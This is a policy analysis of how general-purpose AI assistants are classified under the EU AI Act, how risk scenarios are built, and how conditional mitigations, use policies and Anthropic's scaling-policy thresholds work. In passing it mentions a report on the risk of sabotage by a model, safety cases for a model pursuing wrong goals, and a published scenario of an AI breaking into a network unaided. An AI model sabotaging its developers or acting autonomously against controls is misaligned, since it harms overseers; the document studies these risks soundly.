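The rules for models do not settle what a chat assistant is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) propose an answer. Paragraph 12 concerns systems that a provider presents as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If the provider does not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including those uses, and the system will be high-risk. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

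A hypothetical company sells an assistant to employers as "help with every office task". Its website has a video in which a personnel manager asks the assistant to rank forty applicants, but its terms of service forbid high-risk uses. Recruitment is one of the areas in Annex III, though not every recruitment tool is high-risk. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that the test in the draft is whether the tool materially influences a decision about a person. Tools that filter, score or rank candidates typically do, while tools that only spot duplicate CVs or arrange interviews may not.

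The assistant in the video ranks people, so this use is high-risk. The clause in the terms does not change this, because the video promotes what the clause forbids. The provider would have to carry out an Article 9 assessment for recruitment. Deleting the video would not remove this duty, since "every office task" still includes choosing whom to hire. By the same reasoning, the purpose could extend to scoring loan applicants at a bank or marking exams at a school.

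The provider can avoid this by narrowing the assistant's stated purpose. It could describe the assistant as a tool for drafting and summarising, and state in the advertisements, the contract and the instructions that employers must not use it to evaluate applicants. An employer that used it to rank applicants anyway would be acting outside the intended purpose.

The rule has no effect on uses that are missing from Annex III. If customers used a provider's assistant for companionship, the provider would not have to assess that use under Article 9, even if it advertised it. The Commission must review the list every year and can add to it, but it would first have to notice the use and establish that it is dangerous enough. The law therefore gives providers a finite list of uses to check against and leaves the search for missing uses largely to the Commission.

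### For and against paragraph 12

The definition in Article 3(12) supports much of the Commission's reading. It counts sales materials as evidence of purpose, so a provider that advertises a tool for every use has arguably included high-risk uses in its purpose. Paragraph 12 also addresses a weakness that Boine and Rolnick saw in the Council's text of May 2022. They expected providers to respond to that text by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of use. The rule also gives providers a reason to say what their product is suitable for, which buyers need to know before assessing it.

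In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), BSA, a software industry group, objects that the draft guidelines replace a test of purpose with a test of capability. BSA argues that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system, so all such systems would be classified as high-risk. This overstates what the draft demands. Paragraph 12 concerns how a provider describes and positions its product, which the provider can control even when it cannot control how people use the product.

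BSA makes a stronger case when it asks the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. A strong model can make a passable attempt at most of the office work in Annex III. If feasibility helps determine the purpose, a provider's legal position could change when its model improves, even if its marketing stays the same.

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) raises a related problem in its consultation response, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act defines foreseeable misuse as lying outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 relies on foreseeability to bring uses within that purpose. This makes it hard to say what would still count as misuse of a broadly marketed assistant. The chamber adds that uses evolve and that nobody can define them in advance for every hypothetical scenario. It asks for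 sample wording and a checklist of the minimum information for a statement of purpose.

These requests are reasonable and would be easy to meet. The bigger problem is that a provider that keeps its broad marketing must then do the assessment that Hacker, Engel and Mauer called unworkable. Paragraph 12 does not make that assessment easier. It will work mainly by leading providers to exclude uses, which someone else must then assess.

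The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission had not published a final version by early December. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from the compliance firm Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised one by the end of the year.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

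If an employer ranks applicants with an assistant whose provider has properly excluded that use, Article 25 applies. It transfers the provider's duties to a deployer or other third party in three situations. The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, it substantially modifies one, or it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The employer has done the last of these. It now owes the Article 9 assessment and the technical documentation for a system it did not build. (Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, whoever the provider is.)

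Paragraph 12 is compatible with Article 25, although BSA argues that it is not, because the company that changes the purpose should be solely responsible. Article 25 transfers the duties for a change of purpose only if the system was not already high-risk. If the original purpose included ranking applicants, an employer that uses the system to rank them has not changed its purpose, and the provider keeps its duties. The disagreement is therefore about who decided on the use. DLA Piper sides with the industry, holding that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose. That is difficult to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use that the provider intends.

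An employer that becomes the provider may also lack the information it needs. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one and hand over what it needs to comply. But if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, it is exempt from this duty as well as from the assessment. The employer can still obtain any documentation the rules for models entitle it to, but that may contain little about how the assistant treats applicants. Boine and Rolnick's doubts about schools and local authorities apply fully to such an employer.

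It is also unclear when a system's purpose has changed. If one manager uses a system once to rank job applicants, it is not obvious that she has changed its purpose on her employer's behalf. The digital rights group CDT Europe has asked the Commission to specify when deployers take on the provider's responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. For models, it already has a rough numerical rule. It assumes that a company has become the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

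### The dates now in force

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

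The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The Commission had originally proposed that the rules start only once the standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require the provider in the example to assess how its assistant ranks applicants, whatever its website shows.

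## How hypothetical scenarios stand in for real uses

An assessor who has no record of how people use a system can still work out how they might use it. Assessors usually do this by writing a scenario, which describes a chain of events, not yet observed, that leads from a use of the system to a harm. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to write scenarios. A scenario can also be about ordinary work, such as office paperwork.

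### Building a scenario

A hypothetical benefits office gives its caseworkers a chat assistant without deciding what it is for. A risk assessor begins by choosing an actor, a use and a harm. In this scenario, a caseworker asks the assistant to summarise a claimant's file, and the claimant wrongly loses a payment.

The assessor then writes down the events that connect the use to the harm. The summary leaves out a doctor's letter. The caseworker trusts the summary and does not open the file. Without the letter the claimant seems fit for work, so the caseworker stops the payment, and the claimant fails to get the decision reversed.

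For each link, the assessor estimates how likely it is if the earlier links have happened, and then multiplies the estimates. The table gives one set of guesses for an office that does 10,000 reviews a year with the assistant. It also shows the total if every true value is half or double the guess.

| Link | Guess | Half the guess | Double the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary omits a fact that matters | 2.5% | 1.25% | 5% |
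| The caseworker does not open the file | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| The omission changes the decision | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| The claimant fails to reverse the decision | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| All four | 0.1% | 0.006% | 1.6% |
| People harmed per year | 10 | 0.6 | 160 |

Without data, estimating every link to within a factor of two is a good result, but the true total could still be sixteen times higher or lower than the estimate.

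Some of the errors may cancel out. If each guess were equally likely to be half or double the true value, and the errors were unrelated, the final estimate would be within a factor of four of the truth seven times in eight. But the errors are often related. For example, an assessor who thinks highly of the caseworkers will guess low on both the second and third links. The links can also depend on one another. Suppose the assistant drops letters only from long files, and caseworkers leave 80% of long files unopened. The expected number of people harmed is then 20, even though 2.5% and 40% are both correct averages.

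Data on even a few links narrows the estimate a lot. The office can count omissions in a sample of summaries and log how often caseworkers open the file. If those counts confirmed the first two guesses, the range would shrink to between 2.5 and 40 people a year.

The assessor also rates the severity, for example as several months without income, and combines it with the likelihood. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend doing this with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* uses six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and broad bands of likelihood, because exact figures would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Even with broad bands, the assessor may not know which one applies. If each band covered a factor of ten, the benefits scenario could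 belong in any of four.

### What goes in and what comes out

Methods for writing scenarios differ mainly in where the actors, uses and harms come from.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | The system's properties and the parts of society it could affect | Scenarios with bands for likelihood and severity, and a report card |
| Dark speculation | Catastrophes that a team of writers imagines | Probabilities and losses |
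| Scenario writing by lay people | The experience and worries of non-experts | Stories, and a list of harms drawn from them |
| Uses generated by a language model | A technology and a list of areas of life | Short descriptions of uses, each with a legal risk label |
| Scenarios expanded from real use cases | Uses that practitioners report | Detailed scenarios for testing |

In probabilistic risk assessment, assessors start with the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and means of acting on the world. For each one, they suppose that it reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harms from failure, such as the missing letter at the benefits office, and harms from competence, such as a refusal so persuasive that claimants with good cases give up. They also work backwards from harms. Starting from a wrongly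 stopped payment, they might think of a reminder letter with the wrong deadline, a cause that has nothing to do with summaries.

According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The paper's method therefore gives up some depth to cover more kinds of harm. Team members who disagree compare their reasons and choose the highest reasonable estimate, so the result leans towards caution. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each number so later readers can find the guess that matters most.

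Dark speculation borrows from terrorism insurance. The United States government asks insurers to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the south-west. Insurers had to estimate the cost of damaged property, interrupted business and medical care for workers.

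*Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write scenarios of AI catastrophes in similar detail. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would estimate the probability of each scenario and the loss it would cause, and decision-makers would receive the combined figures. The teams would repeat this regularly so that more events are imagined before they happen. The process is meant to overcome the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Estimating the odds of a frightening story may also calm exaggerated fears. The paper supports the proposal with a mathematical model in which, under reasonable assumptions about costs, the process gives better estimates than observed history alone. The model does not show how well real underwriters would price an AI disaster.

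Both methods rely on specialists, and *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites research showing that experts' forecasts tend to be biased towards what they want a technology to do. In an earlier project led by Kieslich, researchers asked a varied group of people to write stories about generative AI in the news. They then sorted the harms in those stories into 50 types under ten themes, such as labour, security and well-being.

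Barnett and colleagues then tried to get similar stories from GPT-4, a language model. When they gave it only the theme of well-being, nine out of ten stories involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. The model did better when they gave it each of the 50 types by name, so it depended on the list people had produced. The researchers also had GPT-4 rewrite the stories as if the AI Act's transparency rules were in force, and asked 234 people to rate both versions. The raters thought the rules would reduce harms to labour and well-being but do little for security or social cohesion. Because these ratings are opinions about stories, policymakers can use them to see where a rule looks weak, but not to estimate how often a harm will occur.

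Language models can also suggest uses, which many developers find hard to do. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues cite a study of 32,000 model cards, the documents developers publish to describe their models. Only 17% to 23% of the cards had the sections on intended uses and risks filled in. Herdel's team asked GPT-4 for uses of facial recognition in 46 areas of life, because without that list the model would mostly name the best-known uses. For each use, GPT-4 had to state the area, the purpose, the capability involved, who would run the system and whom it would affect. It then labelled the use as prohibited, high-risk, or limited or low risk under the AI Act.

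Compliance experts judged 94.5% of the labels correct. More than half of the uses were high-risk or prohibited, yet developers who had not seen the labels considered most of them only slightly risky for society. The list therefore seems useful for alerting developers to uses they would have missed. But listing the uses of a general assistant is a much larger task, because facial recognition has only one basic function.

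In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) drew six use cases from interviews with 17 experts in the American financial sector, including help for programmers, support for call-centre staff and reports of suspicious transactions. A language model expanded these into 107 scenarios in three steps. It first wrote titles and short descriptions, then added users, benefits and risks, and finally wrote a full story with an objective for the testers. Two researchers checked all the scenarios, with a review after each step.

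This is the most realistic of the five starting points, but it reflects what the experts chose to mention. All six uses were internal to the firms, although the experts stressed that the industry "can't get it wrong" with customers. Choong and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been reluctant to discuss customer-facing uses, or that firms in a cautious industry avoid them. Expanding the six uses into 107 scenarios adds detail about those six but does not cover uses the experts didn't mention.

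### What AI companies publish

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scores them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard). A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

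Risk identification is one of four equally weighted areas. Covering known risks counts for 40% of its score, looking for unknown risks for 20%, and modelling how risks lead to harm for 40%. OpenAI scored 63%, 0% and 18% on these parts, for a weighted total of 32%, the highest of the twelve companies. The median was 16%, and Cohere, Microsoft and Naver were lowest at 7%.

The search for unknown risks was the weakest part, with no company scoring above 10%. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA earned a few points by indicating that their testing might reveal new risks, and the other nine scored zero. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios. In one of Meta's, an AI system breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help. xAI set out five steps in the design of a biological or chemical weapon. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios, so outsiders cannot check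 the last stage of the method.

These scores measure published documents, and a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. They work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and they scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Still, a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 47% for risk identification, so the low scores do not simply reflect the difficulty of the task.

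### Testing a guess

Experiments can replace some of the guesses in a scenario. In one widely discussed scenario, a novice uses a language model to acquire the laboratory skills needed to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this scenario with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence.

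Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models, about five times the actual rate, and 12% without. Growing cells was also easier for novices than the researchers had expected, while assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder. An assessor who had guessed the difficulty of each step separately could have overestimated some and underestimated others.

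The trial is weaker evidence about how much the models helped. The forecasts implied that models would make success 2.25 times as likely. So few people finished that the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast. There were also signs of a modest benefit. More people in the group with models reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it could not rule out zero benefit.

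The trial does not set an upper limit on what later models can do. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than those tested, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Users may also become more skilled, since 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. However, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in manual skills that are hard to teach through text. A newer model might help more with those skills, but finding out would require repeating the trial. The more lasting lesson is that a model's high score on biology questions is a poor guide to what a novice can do with it in a laboratory.

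The benefits office could run a much cheaper trial by taking closed cases, removing a decisive document from some of the summaries, and counting how often caseworkers notice the omission.

### Where scenarios break

Tests of this kind improve the numbers in scenarios that somebody has already written, but do not help with scenarios nobody thought of. Financial experts mentioned internal uses, GPT-4 wrote about mental harm, and most AI companies track between two and four kinds of catastrophe. None of the five methods guarantees that the provider of a general assistant will think of companionship as a use.

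Dramatic cases, such as a bomb in Atlanta, also tend to attract more attention than common ones, such as a doctor's letter missing from a summary. Each added detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. The chance of that bomb at that corner on that morning is practically zero. Insurers can still learn from the exercise because the bomb represents a whole class of attacks, but then they need the probability of the class, and someone must decide what belongs in it. The same applies to the doctor's letter, which represents every fact that a summary might omit. Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes and exclude such everyday harms by design, so a high score would not mean that a company had looked for them.

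Assessors also cannot tell when a list is complete. Herdel and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced 96% of the uses of facial recognition identified in a review of the research literature. About 12% of the uses GPT-4 produced, such as identifying illegal loggers, did not appear in the literature they searched. Each list therefore lacked some uses found in the other, and a use missing from both would not affect either percentage. Herdel's team did not aim for an exhaustive list, and Choong and colleagues think it would be exceedingly difficult to obtain one and keep it up to date, because AI and its applications keep changing.

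### Why write them anyway

Koessler and Schuett recommend scenarios because an organisation can use them to prepare for several futures, recognise warning signs and plan for emergencies. People who defend scenarios do not usually claim that they predict the future, and Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that there is little evidence that the events in them occur and that the results depend heavily on who takes part. One common technique is to choose two important trends and combine them. The benefits office might consider whether caseworkers will use the assistant a little or a lot, and whether appeals will be quick or slow. It should plan first for the worst of the four combinations, heavy use with slow appeals.

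This defence is persuasive for the benefits office. The scenario turned the office's vague worry about AI errors into four separate assumptions, and a caseworker who knows that nobody opens long files can challenge the second one. The scenario also suggests a safeguard of making caseworkers read the medical evidence before they stop a payment. That would catch a misreported date as well as a missing letter, so it would be worth having even if the assessor had imagined the wrong error. A rise in successful appeals would be a warning sign, and the office could decide in advance to suspend the summaries if that happened.

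Preparing for an imagined use helps mainly with real uses that resemble it. If caseworkers start asking the assistant which claimants to investigate for fraud, a rule about reading medical evidence will not protect those claimants, and the number of appeals against stopped payments may not change.

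## How mitigations are made conditional on a use or a capability

The benefits office's rule to suspend the summaries if successful appeals rise is a conditional mitigation, a protective measure that applies only if a stated event, use or capability occurs. Such measures are attractive for general-purpose AI because nobody has to estimate how likely the condition is to be met.

When a mitigation for AI is conditional, the condition is usually a use or a capability. For example, a rule might require a person to review each result if an employer's staff use an assistant to help select job applicants. Another might require the provider to have stronger safeguards in place before release if tests show that a model can do a dangerous task. The rules have a similar form, but the first gives the work to the employer and the second to the provider.

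| | Rule about a use | Rule about a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The provider | The provider |
| Who can see whether X has happened | The deployer, or only the employee at the keyboard | The provider, by testing the model |
| Who must do Y | The deployer | The provider |
| Who checks | The provider, with little information | Mostly the provider, sometimes outside reviewers |

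A rule about a capability is applied almost entirely inside one company, and the main worry is that the company judges itself. The provider also writes the condition in a rule about a use, but only the deployer or the user knows when it applies. Suppose a personnel manager pastes forty CVs into the assistant and asks for the best five. Her employer's lawyer read the contract a year ago, but she never did. A provider that hosts the service might detect that someone is ranking CVs, but it cannot tell whether anyone reviewed the ranking, because any review would happen in the manager's office.

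*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) suggests dividing such work so that each organisation takes on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. Here the employer would watch for the use and arrange the review, and the provider would tell the employer what is known about how the assistant handles CVs. That division seems right, but it requires someone at the employer to turn the sentence in the provider's terms into an instruction that the manager will see.

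### Use policies, instructions and licences

Providers set conditions on use mainly through acceptable-use policies, which list what people may not do with a model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) identifies 127 distinct restrictions across the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. These policies bind users because developers write them into the terms of service or the model's licence. A model card may also list unsuitable uses, but it is not an enforceable contract.

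Anthropic's policy named 69 prohibited uses, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named 6. Of the 30 policies, 26 prohibited misinformation, 8 restricted medical advice and 7 prohibited content related to weapons. Most restrictions were bans, with a blocked request or a closed account as the penalty. A few allowed a use on a condition. AI21 Labs, for example, required human intervention before a customer posted generated content on a public site where more than 100 people might see it. All 30 policies also banned unlawful content, which covers illegal uses that nobody thought to list but not lawful uses such as companionship.

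Providers can set more precise conditions in their instructions to downstream developers, the companies that build products on a model, by specifying which tasks need human review and which protections they recommend. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to pass their use policies on to these companies, but Klyman points out that it does not require anyone to enforce them. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer alone does not exclude a high-risk use. China's 2023 rules go further than the EU's and require providers to act against illegal use, for instance by issuing warnings or suspending the service.

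Licence terms serve the same purpose for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By 2024 more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence. Once someone runs a copy on their own computer, the developer has few ways to see how they use it. The developer's legal position is also weak. Klyman reports doubts about whether copyright protects a trained model, and an argument that a developer cannot sue people who obtained the model from a licensee.

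Enforcement can also fail when cloud companies resell other firms' models. Amazon Web Services offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on less than 60% of the 127 categories, so Amazon would have had to enforce several quite different sets of rules. Klyman found little evidence that such resellers filter requests according to each developer's policy.

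### Whether anyone observes the conditions

Klyman expects businesses to mostly comply with use policies because they want to avoid legal trouble, and thinks most individuals have no wish to generate prohibited content. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about incentives rather than a measurement of compliance. It also fits a ban on malicious software better than a duty to review, because an employer has no reason to want malware but can save an afternoon by skipping the review of forty CVs.

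Some policies also assign duties to people who cannot carry them out. A rule against generating content about self-harm may deter someone who wants to spread it online, but Klyman notes that it makes little sense to hold a vulnerable person responsible for breaking it when they ask a chatbot for help in harming themselves. The policy can still benefit the developer by moving liability to the user. For example, Meta's Llama licences require users to cover third-party claims against Meta that arise from how those users use the model.

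Outsiders can read the rules on use but can rarely find out how models are used or how the rules are enforced. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' disclosures against 100 criteria. Every company published its permitted and prohibited uses. On average, the companies met only 25% of the criteria on usage data, such as how much people use a model and for what, and 29% of those on impact, such as which products and customers depend on it. None gave detailed statistics on the amount of use. Only Anthropic met all five criteria on use policies, which include whether the company publishes figures on enforcement.

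Writer and IBM, the two companies with the best scores for usage data, sell mainly to other businesses. Both disclosed that they lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. Wan and colleagues generally give credit to a company that admits it lacks a piece of information and names who holds it, so a provider can score well without knowing whether its conditions are met.

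Disclosure was still patchy in April 2026, when Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed a partly different group of 13 organisations. The leading providers had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest limited progress. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the public does not know how common other misuse is. A council or an employer that relies on a provider's usage policy as a safeguard therefore has almost no evidence about how well it works. This lack of evidence does not show that users often break the rules, because a provider could enforce its policy strictly and publish nothing.

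Providers could check customers before giving them access. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) lists a ban on high-stakes applications among 27 possible measures and notes that enforcing it requires "know-your-customer" procedures, like those banks use to identify account holders. Such checks might stop a spyware company from opening an account. They would be less likely to stop the personnel manager, whose employer is a respectable firm that bought the assistant for drafting letters. A technical limit, such as the cap OpenAI once put on output length, avoids this problem because it applies to every use, but it therefore restricts harmless uses too.

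### One capability threshold

Providers can at least test for capabilities themselves. Anthropic introduced its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Under a 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. It could also release a model that had crossed a threshold if it had put the required safeguards in place and tested again to confirm that they were sufficient.

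One threshold concerns AI that does AI research. With such AI, development could outpace people's ability to deal with new risks, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post on the 2024 version. In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold into two levels (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have to write a case that identifies the most pressing risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and explains how the company had reduced them.

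On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised a few months earlier to do for models this capable.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy redefined the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, version 3.1 settled on the first meaning. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy. The choice still matters because researchers could get twice as much done while progress sped up by less, for example if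 they ran short of computing power.

In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A document published the day before stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment covers a single model while the decision concerns the direction of the company's research. But a test of one model can no longer settle whether the company has met a threshold of this kind.

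The "then" half of the rule has also changed. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it separated the measures it would take whatever others did from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced a public list of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments". Every three to six months it must publish a report on the risks of its models and the protections against them. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as the current one.

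### Preparation without prediction

The best argument for conditional mitigations is that they get people to build protections before they need them. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop classifiers, programs that detect and block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It put these and other safeguards into use in May 2025, without having had to predict in 2023 which model would need them or when. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but the safeguards exist, and other companies have since adopted similar ones.

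A provider still has to specify what triggers a mitigation, so one that has not thought of companionship cannot write a rule about it. A capability threshold would not cover it either. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar point about harms to fundamental rights, which performance tests do not reveal. They add that thresholds often neglect the circumstances that make a harm likely, which makes it hard to decide how strong the safeguards should be. A condition based on an outcome, like the benefits office's rule about appeals, can cover causes that nobody listed, but it takes effect only after some people have been harmed.

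The provider may also fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. By 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk from the models was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic took precautions in such cases, as a cautious rule should lead it to do, but it found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

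Slower, better tests may come too late. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether models help with biology, and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The 2024 review reported that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. The company responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for, because it could not confidently predict what a larger model would do using its existing methods.

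A company that sets a condition can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Anthropic gave a more respectable reason for version 3.0 of its policy, arguing that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement. It cited a RAND study that described the highest level of security for models as "currently not possible". A commitment that no company can meet does not protect anyone. Yet the original policy was supposed to bind Anthropic most firmly when safeguards became expensive, and the company loosened it before its models reached the higher levels.

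Revisions can also make a policy stricter. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, Anthropic extended its rules to prevent people from using its models to find new ways of breaking widely used encryption. Freezing a provider's conditions would stop it from responding to uses it had missed. It would be better to require someone other than the provider to agree before a condition is weakened.

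The person who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold may also have a conflict of interest. Commenters on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* disagreed about the chief executive's role in the 2024 version. One objected that the person deciding had a huge incentive to release models. Another replied that the chief executive would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model had not crossed a threshold. Even on that reading, the chief executive made the final decision and had an interest in the answer.

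Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts about thresholds set by a third party that would immediately halt development or release. Between 51% and 78% agreed that these would be effective, depending on the type of risk. However, the experts were asked to assume that the law required the thresholds and that competent regulators oversaw them, and fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry. A third party would also need the companies' test results. Wan and colleagues found that 7 of the 13 companies disclosed risk thresholds, but only 4 tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

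## What comparisons of predicted and actual use show

Some companies and researchers have checked expectations about the use and misuse of AI against what people then did.

The surprises fall into the same three groups as the mistakes that can spoil an estimate of expected harm. The first is an unlisted use, as companionship was for the provider of the hypothetical assistant. The second is a misjudged frequency, when the assessor listed a use but expected it to be much rarer or more common than it was. The third is unexpected behaviour, when people used the system as expected but the model did something the assessor had not foreseen.

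Each mistake needs its own remedy. A provider may find an unlisted use by writing more scenarios, but cannot learn from them how many people ask for medical advice at weekends. Counting those people will not show that the model has started to flatter them.

### GPT-3 and the propaganda OpenAI prepared for

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compared the misuse the company had prepared for with the misuse it had found.

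OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which a government or another group spreads misleading political content. It designed its customer rules and detection work around that danger and a few others, such as malware written with its programming model, Codex. It then caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

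OpenAI wrote that it had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had anticipated the rest but expected less of it. It did not say which examples belonged to which group, but it described spam and role-play as less prominent in its early assessments than influence operations. This suggests that it had identified both uses but underestimated how common they would be.

The same expectation led OpenAI to limit how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content could be the greater risk. OpenAI had listed the right use but again misjudged frequency, expecting long articles to matter more than short posts.

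In OpenAI's account, the closest example of an unlisted use is GPT-3 as a commercial product. When the company first worked on GPT-3, it thought of the model as an internal research project and filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have for a commercial service.

Outsiders cannot check how wrong the expectations were, because OpenAI did not give figures for each type of misuse. The preparations may also have worked, if people who wanted to spread propaganda saw the rules and went elsewhere. But OpenAI also found that existing test sets often did not reflect the misuse it saw, which gave it a second reason to doubt its early assessments. Some used prompts in a different style from those of real users, and some left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be correlated with misuse.

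### Model cards, research and recorded incidents

One company's experience may be unusual. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison, between the risks developers and researchers describe and the harms the press reports.

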